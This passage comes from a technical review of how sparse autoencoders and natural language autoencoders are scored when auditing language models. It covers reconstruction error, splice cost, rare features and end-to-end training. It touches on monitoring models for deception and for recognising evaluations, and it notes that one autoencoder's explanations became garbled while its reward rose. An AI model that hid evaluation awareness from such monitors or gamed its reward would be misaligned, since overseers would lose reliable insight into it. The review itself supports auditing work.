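| Specialized, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialized SAE was 12.5 percentage points better before the researchers retrained the classifier, but only half a point better afterward. The advantage lasted only for the small dictionaries, which fits the view that specialization helps most when latents are scarce. But gender and these two professions are not rare concepts, so the experiment mostly tests control over common ones.

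Chanin's later audit gives another reason to treat better repair as weak evidence that the specialized dictionary contains more of the model's features. The audit included a benchmark based on the same repair method, and on synthetic data, SAEs that recovered the features better often scored worse on it. The correlation between feature recovery and benchmark score was −0.31 with 50 latents removed and −0.64 with 500 removed. Muhamed and colleagues removed up to 200 and used labeled data to choose the number.

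### Tilting the loss toward the worst examples

Even within selected text, some concepts are much rarer than others, so Muhamed and colleagues also trained specialized SAEs with the tilted loss from their story-model experiment, (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss)). This makes each token's influence on training proportional to e^(t × loss), instead of equal for every token as in ordinary training.

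Suppose a batch has four tokens. The first three each have a loss of 1, and the fourth has a loss of 4 because the SAE missed a feature. The table shows how the tilt shifts training toward the fourth token.

| Tilt t | Tilted loss | Influence of the fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.75 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.75 | 87% |
| Very large | 4 | nearly 100% |

At t = 1, the three ordinary tokens share the remaining 13% of the weight. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion, which give almost all the weight to the token with the highest loss in each batch.

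The tilt can only reweight tokens that are in the batch. A feature that fires on one token in a million appears in about one of every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens, so an SAE trained on ordinary text would still seldom have a chance to learn it. Retrieval helps by making the feature more common. The tilt also can't distinguish a token with a rare concept from one that is hard to reconstruct for some other reason, such as being part of garbled text, so the SAE may use latents on the second kind.

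On physics text, rare tokens made up a larger share of vocabulary coverage for the tilted SAEs than for the specialized SAE trained on the plain average. This comparison scales each SAE's total coverage to 100%, so it doesn't show that the tilted SAEs covered more rare tokens in absolute terms. Descriptions of the tilted SAEs' latents were also better at predicting activations on new text. At an L0 of 85 to 100, the tilted SAEs affected the model's predictions about as much as the SAE without the tilt, but outside that range their reconstructions were worse.

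The tilt made latents fire more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues consider this useful for detection, where missing a concept is the main worry, and less useful for changing one concept without affecting others. They suggest labeling the latents that respond to rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one fires strongly. They also warn that the exponentials slow training and can make it numerically unstable.

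Retrieval has a more basic limit, since it needs seed text and a poor seed gives a poor dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues name detecting deception as a possible use but did not test it, and an auditor would first need text in which the model is deceptive. Tilting needs no examples, which makes it more attractive for dangers nobody has thought of. But they used tilting to train only one SAE from scratch on text not selected for a topic, the 64-latent SAE for the story model.

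## What the unexplained part of the activations contains

An SAE's dark matter, the part of an activation x that the reconstruction x̂ leaves out, is the error vector

e = x − x̂ = x − SAE(x)

Since x is the sum of x̂ and e, anything in the activation that is missing from the reconstruction must be in the error.

"Dark matter" has two other uses. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses it mostly for features that the model represents as directions but the dictionary lacks, such as the London boroughs that have no latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. Some people use it for the error that would remain however large the SAE became.

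A latent that activates too weakly can leave a reconstruction error even when the dictionary isn't missing any concepts. When a rare concept is missing, it adds almost nothing to the average error, and a larger SAE may well learn it. Below, "dark matter" means only the error vector.

### The constant in the scaling laws

Interest in the error grew out of the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4. If the error followed a simple power law, every tenfold increase in dictionary size would cut it by the same proportion, and it would eventually approach zero. Their measurements fitted much better with an added constant. For n latents, of which k are active on each token, the fitted law has the form

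FVU = A(k) × n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and B(k), the floor, does not. With their coefficients and k = 32, the law gives these values:

| Latents | Shrinking term | Floor | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 41.9% |
| 1,048,576 | 15.7% | 19.9% | 35.6% |
| 16,777,216 | 10.0% | 19.9% | 29.9% |

In the largest dictionary, the floor makes up two thirds of the error. Allowing more active latents lowers it only slowly, to 17.7% at k = 128.

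The floor is an extrapolation, though, and its value depends on the fit. Gao and colleagues also fitted the error against training compute and got 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084), where C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. Under this fit, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would leave 14.6% of the variance unexplained, and the floor is 9%, about half the floor from the other fit.

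The error floor describes the trend over dictionary sizes that people can train. It cannot be a strict limit for all sizes, because an SAE with a latent for every possible activation would have no error.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor in the reconstruction error, and suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment that supports this. The error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.04 on random Gaussian data, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. A dictionary ten times larger therefore removes about 45% of the error on real activations but only 9% on noise. In a mixture of the two, the structured part of the error would shrink first, and the remainder would barely fall as the dictionary grew.

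An auditor could ignore a floor made of noise. A floor made of information that SAEs cannot represent would be a more serious problem.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vectors of 329 public SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, which were trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations from general text, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because those are easier to reconstruct. This also excluded the massive activations on first tokens. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

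They first predicted the size of the error. For each SAE, they looked for a single vector a such that

a · x ≈ ‖e‖²

and scored the prediction by R², the fraction of the target's variance that a regression explains. R² was between 70% and 95% for most SAEs, though it was lower in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the length of the activation, did much worse except in the first few layers.

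Missing features would produce this result. Suppose a missing feature has length 3 whenever it is present and is perpendicular to everything else. It adds 9 to the squared error when present and 0 when absent. The activation's component along the feature's direction is 3 or 0, so multiplying that component by 3 gives exactly what the feature adds to the squared error. A sum of such terms predicts the squared error for any number of missing features.

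Next, they predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix B such that

Bx ≈ e

This worked less well. R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as dictionaries became wider or used more active latents. SAEs tend to make reconstructions too short, by about 10% in Gemma Scope, but the matrix did more than correct this. If it had only corrected length, the predicted error would have pointed almost exactly along x, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

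Engels and colleagues summarize this result as "about half" of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that the R² here is an average over the activation's coordinates, not the share of the total error that the regression explains. A coordinate with very little error counts as much in this average as one with a lot.

A predictable error size is better evidence of missing features than a predictable error vector, because a linear map can predict the error vector even when the error is pure noise. If the activation contains noise along a direction that no latent covers, the error is the activation's component along that direction, so a linear map predicts it perfectly. A linear map cannot predict the size of that error, because noise of +2 and noise of −2 produce errors of the same size.

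### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The regression splits each error vector into two parts:

e = Bx + r

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder r the nonlinear error. They measured both errors for dictionaries of increasing size, keeping L0 fixed. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat too.

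They then divided the linear error into two parts. They call the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows "absent features", because it presumably consists of features that larger SAEs learn. They keep the name "linear error" for the part that would remain at unlimited dictionary size if the trends continued.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Shi and colleagues give the fitted total as 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317). Engels and colleagues found the two parts of the error about equal in size for one SAE with about 16,000 latents. Together, these figures give a rough breakdown as shares of the activations' variance:

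| Latents | Total unexplained | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

If this is right, most of the error that a million-latent dictionary leaves at this layer would remain even with more latents. The measurements show only that the part of the error called "absent features" shrinks as dictionaries grow, so the name is an interpretation.

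Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. For pairs of SAEs from layer 20, Engels and colleagues found that multiplying the smaller SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger SAE's errors well, although less well when the sizes were further apart. An auditor who switches to a larger SAE is therefore not getting an independent check.

### What the nonlinear error is made of

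Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. They support this with three comparisons:

- Its size was harder to predict from the activation. If it were a sum of nearly perpendicular features, the size should be easy to predict, as it was for the original activations.
- New SAEs reconstructed it less well. After training on about 100 million tokens, an SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error.
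- The new SAE's latents were harder to interpret. When a language model used descriptions of the latents to predict where they would be active, its accuracy was about five percentage points lower.

These differences support the same conclusion, but the last two are small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so that error has some structure.

The researchers also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. A slower, more thorough method of choosing which latents to activate cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the model predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so some of it is related to what those SAEs captured, but most remains unexplained.

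They propose that an activation consists of sparse features plus a dense component, which could be noise or something else that doesn't fit into a few directions. Under this explanation, the error has three sources: the dense component, features the SAE has not learned, and mistakes the SAE makes with features it has learned. They suspect that the nonlinear error is mostly these mistakes.

To test whether the split could separate the sources, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise. The estimates tracked the noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 for noise in the activations and 0.90 for noise in the reconstructions. However, the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, even without noise. They think random directions are a poor stand-in for a model's features. This is plausible, but the split then depends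 on real activations being more like SAE reconstructions than like combinations of random directions.

Error classed as "nonlinear" can also come from losing information that was represented linearly. Suppose a feature has strength 0, 1 or 3, each equally often, and its latent stays at zero for anything below 2. The error is then 0, 1 and 0. The best linear prediction explains less than 4% of the variance in that error, so almost all of it counts as nonlinear, even though the feature is an ordinary direction and the dictionary has a latent for it. A faint sign of harmful intent could be lost in this way.

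The results also give almost no evidence about whether very rare features are in the linear error, the nonlinear error or neither. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 0.15 times on average in the 150,000 activations used to fit the regression, so the fitting data probably contain no examples of it.

### Later explanations of the floor

These results come from dictionaries released in 2024, and most of the detailed comparisons cover two layers of Gemma. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) extended the scaling analysis to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They attribute part of the error to the shape of the activations. Sums of a few directions form a flat surface, so if activations lie on a curved surface, the reconstruction can match it closely only over a small area. The mismatch grows with the curvature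 and with the square of the distance from where the two surfaces touch.

To separate the effects of curvature and the number of dimensions, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew. Curvature better predicted the error at the largest dictionary size, accounting for 51% of its variation, compared with 23% for the number of dimensions. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

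The evidence from Gemma is thinner because only six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the floor was higher in layers with more curvature and more dimensions, but this compares only three layers per model. Zaher and colleagues do not claim that the floor would persist at unlimited SAE size. They also left out the most extreme tokens when averaging the errors, which makes the trends more stable but the floors less informative about rare cases.

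If curvature accounts for some of the reconstruction error, then part of what is unexplained belongs to concepts the dictionary already covers. For example, if a model represents the days of the week as a circle, the dictionary would leave an error wherever a few straight directions approximate the circle badly, and that error would contain no unknown concept.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) analyzes which features an ideal dictionary can leave in its error, assuming an SAE with an L1 penalty whose training finds the best latent values for every activation. A feature can stay in the error if it varies freely while each latent is inactive, but not all of it can stay there if it occurs only when a particular latent is active. For example, "labrador" occurs only with "dog", so a dictionary with a latent for "dog" can lower its loss by mixing some of the "labrador"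 direction into that latent.

On this account, features that occur independently of everything in the dictionary are the most likely to be missing completely, while features that always accompany another feature are more likely to be blended into that feature's latent. But the theory also implies that an ideal dictionary with spare latents would have no large errors on any training token, because adding a latent to fix even one would be worthwhile. A feature would therefore not remain in the error just because it was rare, as long as the dictionary had room for it.

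Dorrell also checked his conditions on SAEs trained on activations from GPT-2 small. On text like the SAEs' training data, pairs of latents satisfied the conditions, but on computer code many did not. The errors on code contained structure that a dictionary trained on code could have used, especially around whitespace. So the contents of the error depend on the text as well as on the model and the dictionary.

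### Dictionaries for a single domain

Training an SAE on the kind of text one wants to study should therefore leave less structure in the error. Muhamed and colleagues had specialized SAEs for physics and toxic text, and O'Neill and colleagues tested the idea on medical text. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with between 16,384 and about a million latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs trained on general text.

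The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance at every sparsity level. They had latents for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while the general SAE's latents on the same text included ones for the word "often" and for forms of "get".

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the error analysis on the 9B model and found that both the size and the direction of the medical SAEs' errors were harder to predict from the activation than those of general SAEs. This fits the view that much of the linear error in general SAEs consists of features they had too few latents to represent, since an SAE that can use its latents for medicine leaves fewer medical features in its error.

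There are other possible reasons for the improvement. All the examples had the same question-and-answer format, which only the medical SAEs could exploit. Training also used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, which leaves little unseen text of the same kind for testing. The account of the nonlinear error is also hard to follow, because O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs but describe these SAEs' nonlinear remainder as smaller. They define nonlinear FVU as a share of the activations' variance, so on the same text a smaller remainder cannot give a higher FVU.

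Their conclusion that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a domain requires is too strong, because an error that is hard to predict linearly can still contain faint features that fell below a latent's threshold and features too rare to influence the regression.

### From structured error to hidden danger

Large, predictable reconstruction error has structure in a limited sense, because a regression could not predict the error on new activations without some regular relationship between activation and error. To conclude that this structure includes features the auditor needs to see, we must also assume that some of it is information about a safety-relevant concept and that the reconstruction does not already carry that information. Neither Engels and colleagues nor O'Neill and colleagues tested that assumption.

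The error of a given SAE could easily contain nothing dangerous. It might consist of noise in directions without latents, reconstructed vectors that are slightly too short, gaps in the approximation of familiar curved features, and thousands of mundane concepts the SAE has no latents for, such as particular coffee shops and street names. All of these can make the error large or predictable.

Finding a concept in the error does not prove that the SAE has lost it. If an SAE recovers 90% of a feature's strength, the other 10% is in the error, and a probe might detect the feature there even though the dictionary has a good latent for it. To show a loss, a researcher would need examples labeled for the concept, and would compare how well a probe detects it in the original activation, the reconstruction and the error.

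## Scoring by the model's loss instead

Without labeled examples, researchers can still check whether a model's predictions depend on what an SAE leaves out. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the predictions change. Like reconstruction error, the result is usually an average over ordinary text.

### Splice cost and loss recovered

The procedure is known as splicing. At one layer, the experimenter replaces each activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and lets the later layers run as usual. The model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3.0 nats. The splice cost is the rise in average loss:

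splice cost = spliced loss − original loss

Many papers report loss recovered instead. This compares the splice with a zero ablation, in which the experimenter sets the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = (zero-ablation loss − spliced loss) ÷ (zero-ablation loss − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the zero-ablation loss is 12.0 and the spliced loss is 3.3. Loss recovered is then 8.7/9, or 96.7%, even though splicing raises the loss by 0.3 nats. With that increase, the model typically gives the right token only 74% of the probability it gave before.

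The percentage is high because the baseline loss is so high. Assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the ablated model in this example predicts worse than uniform guessing. With a baseline loss of 6.0, the same SAE would recover 90%, and with a baseline of 4.0, only 70%. With the original baseline, an SAE that increased the loss three times as much when spliced in would still recover 90%.

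Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. Yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a comparison they consider more natural.

Loss looks only at the token that came next, so it can miss other changes. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three tokens, and the spliced model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions, P before splicing and Q after:

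KL(P‖Q) = sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible next tokens

Here it is 0.42 nats. If the next token followed the probabilities in P, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence.

### Errors weighted by their effect

KL divergence is zero when the reconstruction is perfect and can never be negative. Perfect reconstruction is therefore a minimum, and near a minimum a smooth function has no first-order term. For a small error vector e, what remains is

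KL divergence ≈ ½ eᵀFe

The matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Zaher and colleagues give its form for an activation:

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where p is the list of next-token probabilities and J records how the model's score for each possible token changes with the activation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that swapping P and Q gives the same quadratic term. Engineers who compress models use the same approximation for rounding errors in weights, and *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) notes that it relies on smoothness and small errors.

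Take two perpendicular directions. The first has a sensitivity of 0.001 and the second has a sensitivity of 50:

| Error | Squared error | KL divergence, ½eᵀFe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 along the first direction | 1 | 0.0005 nats |
| 0.1 along the second direction | 0.01 | 0.25 nats |

The second error is 100 times smaller by squared error but raises the model's loss 500 times as much. Scoring by loss is a case of weighted distortion from rate-distortion theory, with weights determined by the model instead of chosen by an engineer. It improves on variance explained because it gives a large weight to a faint direction that has a large effect.

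F changes with the activation, so it doesn't give a fixed list of important directions. It also has directions of zero sensitivity, which Zaher and colleagues describe as invisible to the output. Their "output" is the prediction at the same token, but a model can store information at one token and use it many tokens later. Splicing throughout a passage captures those later effects if the passage is long enough to contain them.

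### Good reconstruction, damaged predictions

If squared error and splice cost always agreed, none of this would matter much. Delisle and Tan measured both for their middle-layer SAEs:

| Model | Variance explained | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 0.089 |
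| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 0.080 |

The SAE that explains the least variance raises the model's loss the least when its reconstruction is spliced in. Models may differ in how much they depend on their middle layer, and each loss increase comes from one SAE and about 18,000 predictions, so small differences in the table mean little. Even so, variance explained does not predict the loss increases in the table.

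*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports a more extreme case. In the middle layer of Pythia-410M, an SAE with eight active latents per token explained 96.1% of the variance, but splicing it in raised the loss by 76.5%. The corresponding SAE for the smaller Pythia-70M explained only 80.7% and raised the loss by 66%. The squared error was 3.7 times as large in the larger model, but the activations had 18 times the variance, so the error was a smaller fraction of the total. Massive activations tend to inflate variance in this way.

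The comparison between the two models is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the rise in loss overlap, at 62% to 95% for the larger model and 53% to 83% for the smaller, and each SAE trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 active latents, training on 100 million tokens reduced the rise from 28.6% to 8.0% in the larger model and from 26.9% to 10.2% in the smaller, which reversed their order. The difference between scoring by loss and scoring by variance explained remains. Training the eight-latent SAE for Pythia-70M on five times as much text halved the rise in loss, to 33%, but increased variance explained by less than six points.

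Squared error is a better guide when the SAEs being compared differ in fewer ways. Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed, changed only the size of the SAE, and found that squared error had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Someone choosing between sizes of the same type of SAE can probably trust it. The relationship changes across SAE types, since their TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than other types with the same squared error.

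### The dispute over pathological errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared splicing SAE reconstructions into GPT-2 small with moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. At every layer, the reconstructions changed the output more, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. The gap remained when he altered the activation at a single token, so it did not come only from errors building up across a passage. He called the errors pathological and took them as a sign that SAEs make systematic mistakes that lowering reconstruction error might not fix.

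The formula ½eᵀFe shows how errors of equal length can do unequal damage, because the model may be more sensitive to some directions than others. It also suggests an objection to using random errors of the same length as a baseline. A random error is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, including many in which real activations hardly vary and which may have little effect on later layers, so almost any realistic error would do more damage.

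An earlier baseline moved the original activation toward a random one, which partly subtracts the original. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that this subtraction by itself makes the output change more, and they tested a fairer baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation along the difference between the two. They also tried differences between pairs of real activations.

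Compared with the new baselines, SAE errors no longer had an unusual effect on the output. At layer 6 they changed it about as much as the artificial differences did, and at other layers sometimes more and sometimes less. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which is slightly too strong because the variation between layers is unexplained. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a compatible result from a different test, which moved activations step by step toward a target and recorded where the output changed fastest. The fastest change came on average at step 41.1 for real targets, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions of them and 52.5 for random targets. The small delay for reconstructions suggests they lost a little information.

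Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's measurements but interpret them differently. Calling SAE errors "pathological" looks wrong, at least for GPT-2 small. But the new baseline, the difference between two activations, isn't very reassuring either. If activations are sums of features, that difference is also a sum of features, some added and some removed. An SAE error that does as much damage as such a difference behaves as we would expect if it contained features the model uses. The test can't identify those features, or distinguish a missing rare feature from small errors in many common ones.

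### Damage that the average hides

Adding 10 nats to the loss on a token divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000. If this happens on one token in a million, the mean loss rises by 10⁻⁵ nats, one thirty-thousandth of the 0.3-nat increase in the earlier example. Scoring by loss gives more weight to features that strongly influence the output, but the mean still weights the damage from losing a feature by its firing rate p.

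If a feature doesn't affect the model's next-token predictions on the test text, omitting it from the spliced-in reconstruction doesn't raise the loss, however common the feature is. If the feature representing "this is an evaluation" is of this kind, an SAE could delete it without raising the loss, though variance explained would fall slightly. Loss is therefore less sensitive than squared error to missing information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the current predictions.

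Reporting the tail of the per-token loss increase, as well as the mean, helps reveal rare damage. Suppose one SAE raises the loss by 0.3 nats on every token, and another raises it by 0.2 nats on 99% of tokens and 10.2 on the rest. The mean increase is 0.3 nats for both, but the 99.5th percentile is 0.3 for the first and 10.2 for the second. KL divergence works better than loss here, because an error can raise the probability of the correct token by chance, which lowers the loss.

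The difficulty is getting enough text. If an event occurs independently on a fraction p of tokens, a sample of n tokens includes it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an event that happens on one token in a million, samples of the sizes in these experiments give:

| Sample | Tokens | Chance of at least one occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan, splice cost | about 18,000 | 1.8% |
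| *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* | about 51,000 | 5% |
| Lee and Heimersheim | about 2 million | 86% |
| Needed for a 95% chance | about 3 million | 95% |

These chances are too high for features that are active in clusters. If a feature for harmful intent is active on 500 tokens in a row and then inactive for 500 million, a sample of three million tokens from a few thousand documents will probably miss it.

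Including the event once is also not enough for a percentile to show it. In two million tokens, the 99.9th percentile is roughly the value for the 2,000th worst token, and the event accounts for only about two tokens. The 99.9999th percentile depends on a couple of tokens, so the estimate would vary a lot from one sample to the next. An average over the worst 0.1% would vary less, but it dilutes the event among the other 1,998 tokens.

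The maximum avoids the dilution, but it tends to grow with sample size, so a more thorough test makes an SAE look worse. It may also come from something unimportant, such as a garbled string. When Gurnee listed the tokens with the largest excess damage in one layer, he saw no obvious pattern, and the damage did not correlate with how common a token was. Someone would have to read the worst cases to find out whether any mattered for safety. That seems worth doing, since it takes little effort beyond the splice and needs no prior list of concepts.

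### Training on the output

If we care about the effect on the output, we could train an SAE on it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues did this on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They kept the language model fixed, replaced the squared error in the SAE's loss with the KL divergence after splicing, and kept the sparsity penalty.

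At the same L0, the splice cost was less than 45% of that of standard SAEs. The saving shows up as sparsity too. Three SAEs at layer 6 had roughly similar costs but needed very different numbers of latents:

| Training target | Splice cost (nats) | L0 | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| Output | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| Output and activations at later layers | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

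Larger dictionaries and more training text did not noticeably help the standard SAEs. Braun and colleagues conclude that standard training uses latents for structure that has little effect on the model's predictions.

However, when an SAE was trained only to match the model's output, the activations in later layers differed much more from the original ones than they did with a standard SAE, so the model seems to have reached similar predictions by a different route. The SAE's latents also varied a lot between training runs. Both problems are serious for an auditor, who wants to know what the original model computes. Adding the reconstruction error at later layers to the training loss largely fixed them.

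Even with that addition, Braun and colleagues found a direction that the standard SAE represented faithfully and the new one did not. The direction mattered little to the output, so this result suits their purpose, but an auditor might want that direction. When an SAE is trained on the output alone, a latent for a feature that never affects predictions on the training text adds to the sparsity penalty without reducing the output loss. The best SAE therefore omits the latent, even if the feature is large and active on half of all tokens. If a feature affects predictions only rarely, the benefit of representing it is still multiplied by p.

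Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that explanations of a network ought to explain its performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that. This is a reasonable defense of the training method, but if an SAE was trained to minimize the increase in the model's loss from splicing in its reconstructions, that increase is still not an independent check on the SAE.

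Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the directions of latents from all three kinds of SAE. The end-to-end latents changed the model's output no more than standard ones did, and latents from SAEs trained only to match the output changed it least. In a longer write-up of the experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) suggests that end-to-end training may lower the divergence by exploiting regions where activations do not normally lie. The comparison may be unfair because he used SAEs with similar L0, and end-to-end SAEs account for more of the model's performance at a given L0.

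Another obstacle is that end-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) uses a faster schedule, with squared error alone for the first 475 million tokens and KL divergence added for the last 25 million.

### Similar scores, different latents

The rise in loss from splicing in an SAE's reconstruction measures the reconstruction as a whole, but auditors mostly look at individual latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs that perform alike also learn the same latents. They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, keeping the number of training steps fixed, and paired each latent from a smaller run with one from the 500-million-token run. They counted a pair as a strict match if comparing encoder directions and comparing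 decoder directions gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens were enough to bring loss recovered close to the reference, but only 2.2% of the latents strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 28.9% did. On a looser test, matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents even in the smallest run. But a latent and its partner can respond to different things. In one weakly aligned pair from another SAE, the small run's latent responded to the word "average" and its counterpart to mathematical formatting.

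Loss recovered is measured relative to zero ablation, which makes scores look high, so some of the similarity in performance may come from the choice of baseline. A 100% match between SAEs is also not a realistic standard, because Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points shared only 44% to 68% of their latents, by a test based only on decoder directions. The fall to 2.2% is still much too large for this variation to explain easily.

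*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a similar gap within single training runs. On a small model that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between dictionaries from different starting points kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A researcher who stopped training when the loss leveled off would have a dictionary whose latents still depended largely on its starting point.

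### Can activations alone show what a model uses?

Standard SAEs are trained only on activations. Some researchers argue that no method with this limitation can reliably find the features a model uses, however good its reconstruction. For example, suppose two models have identical first twelve layers, but only one has later layers that use a direction w to decide whether to refuse a request. Both models have the same layer 12 activations on every possible text, so any method based only on those activations must produce the same dictionary for both, and that dictionary can't show which model uses w.

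This argument is hard to fault logically, but it may not matter much in practice. Training all of a model's layers together puts some pressure on early layers to compute what later layers need. Braun and colleagues grant that if activations were built from a small, finite set of true features, an SAE trained on squared error would find them. Gao and colleagues' power law also suggests that better reconstruction usually preserves more of what the model uses. The evidence from individual latents is more mixed. Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE directions affected the output more than random ones did, but whether they also had more effect than the fairer baseline depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

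An auditor doesn't always need to know what information the model uses. If activations reveal that a user is planning a poisoning, a monitor can act on this even if no later layer does. Limiting the search to directions that affect the output would discard such information. But monitoring doesn't explain why the model refused, or whether it would have behaved differently had it not recognized a test. Answering these causal questions requires changing the activation and observing what the model does, on text where the change could affect its behavior.

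## Text explanations trained on reconstruction

An SAE gives an auditor a list of active latents that someone still has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in a few paragraphs of English. One language model writes the description, and a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Developers train and grade the pair on squared error, as they do with SAEs. A low error therefore leaves open whether the text mentions what an auditor needs to know and whether its statements are true.

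### How an NLA works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models and several open models. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study.

The first half, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation x in place of one token's embedding. It then generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second half, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that x came from. It processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction x̂.

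Training has two stages. The first is a warm start on examples, because a verbalizer that hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of an embedding writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write each list from the activation at the end of its snippet, and the reconstructor learns to turn the list back into the activation. Claude is given only the text, so its lists are guesses about what the activation contains. After this stage, the NLA explains 30–40% of the variance.

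The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and those whose reconstructions have a lower squared error earn a higher reward. The reconstructor trains on the same texts by regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start. The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance. The reward doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true, complete or readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

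An SAE has a limited number of latents for representing features. An NLA instead uses English, which already has words for many rare things, but its explanations are limited in length. Suppose that mentioning a safety test would remove an error of 0.01 on a particular token, and quoting the last word of the text would remove 0.05. If there is room for only one, the quotation earns more reward, however rare or common safety tests are. So an NLA should be better than an SAE at keeping features that are rare but large, though it still gets few training examples that call for describing them. Like an SAE, it has little incentive to include features that are small whenever they occur.

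### Evidence that explanations are informative

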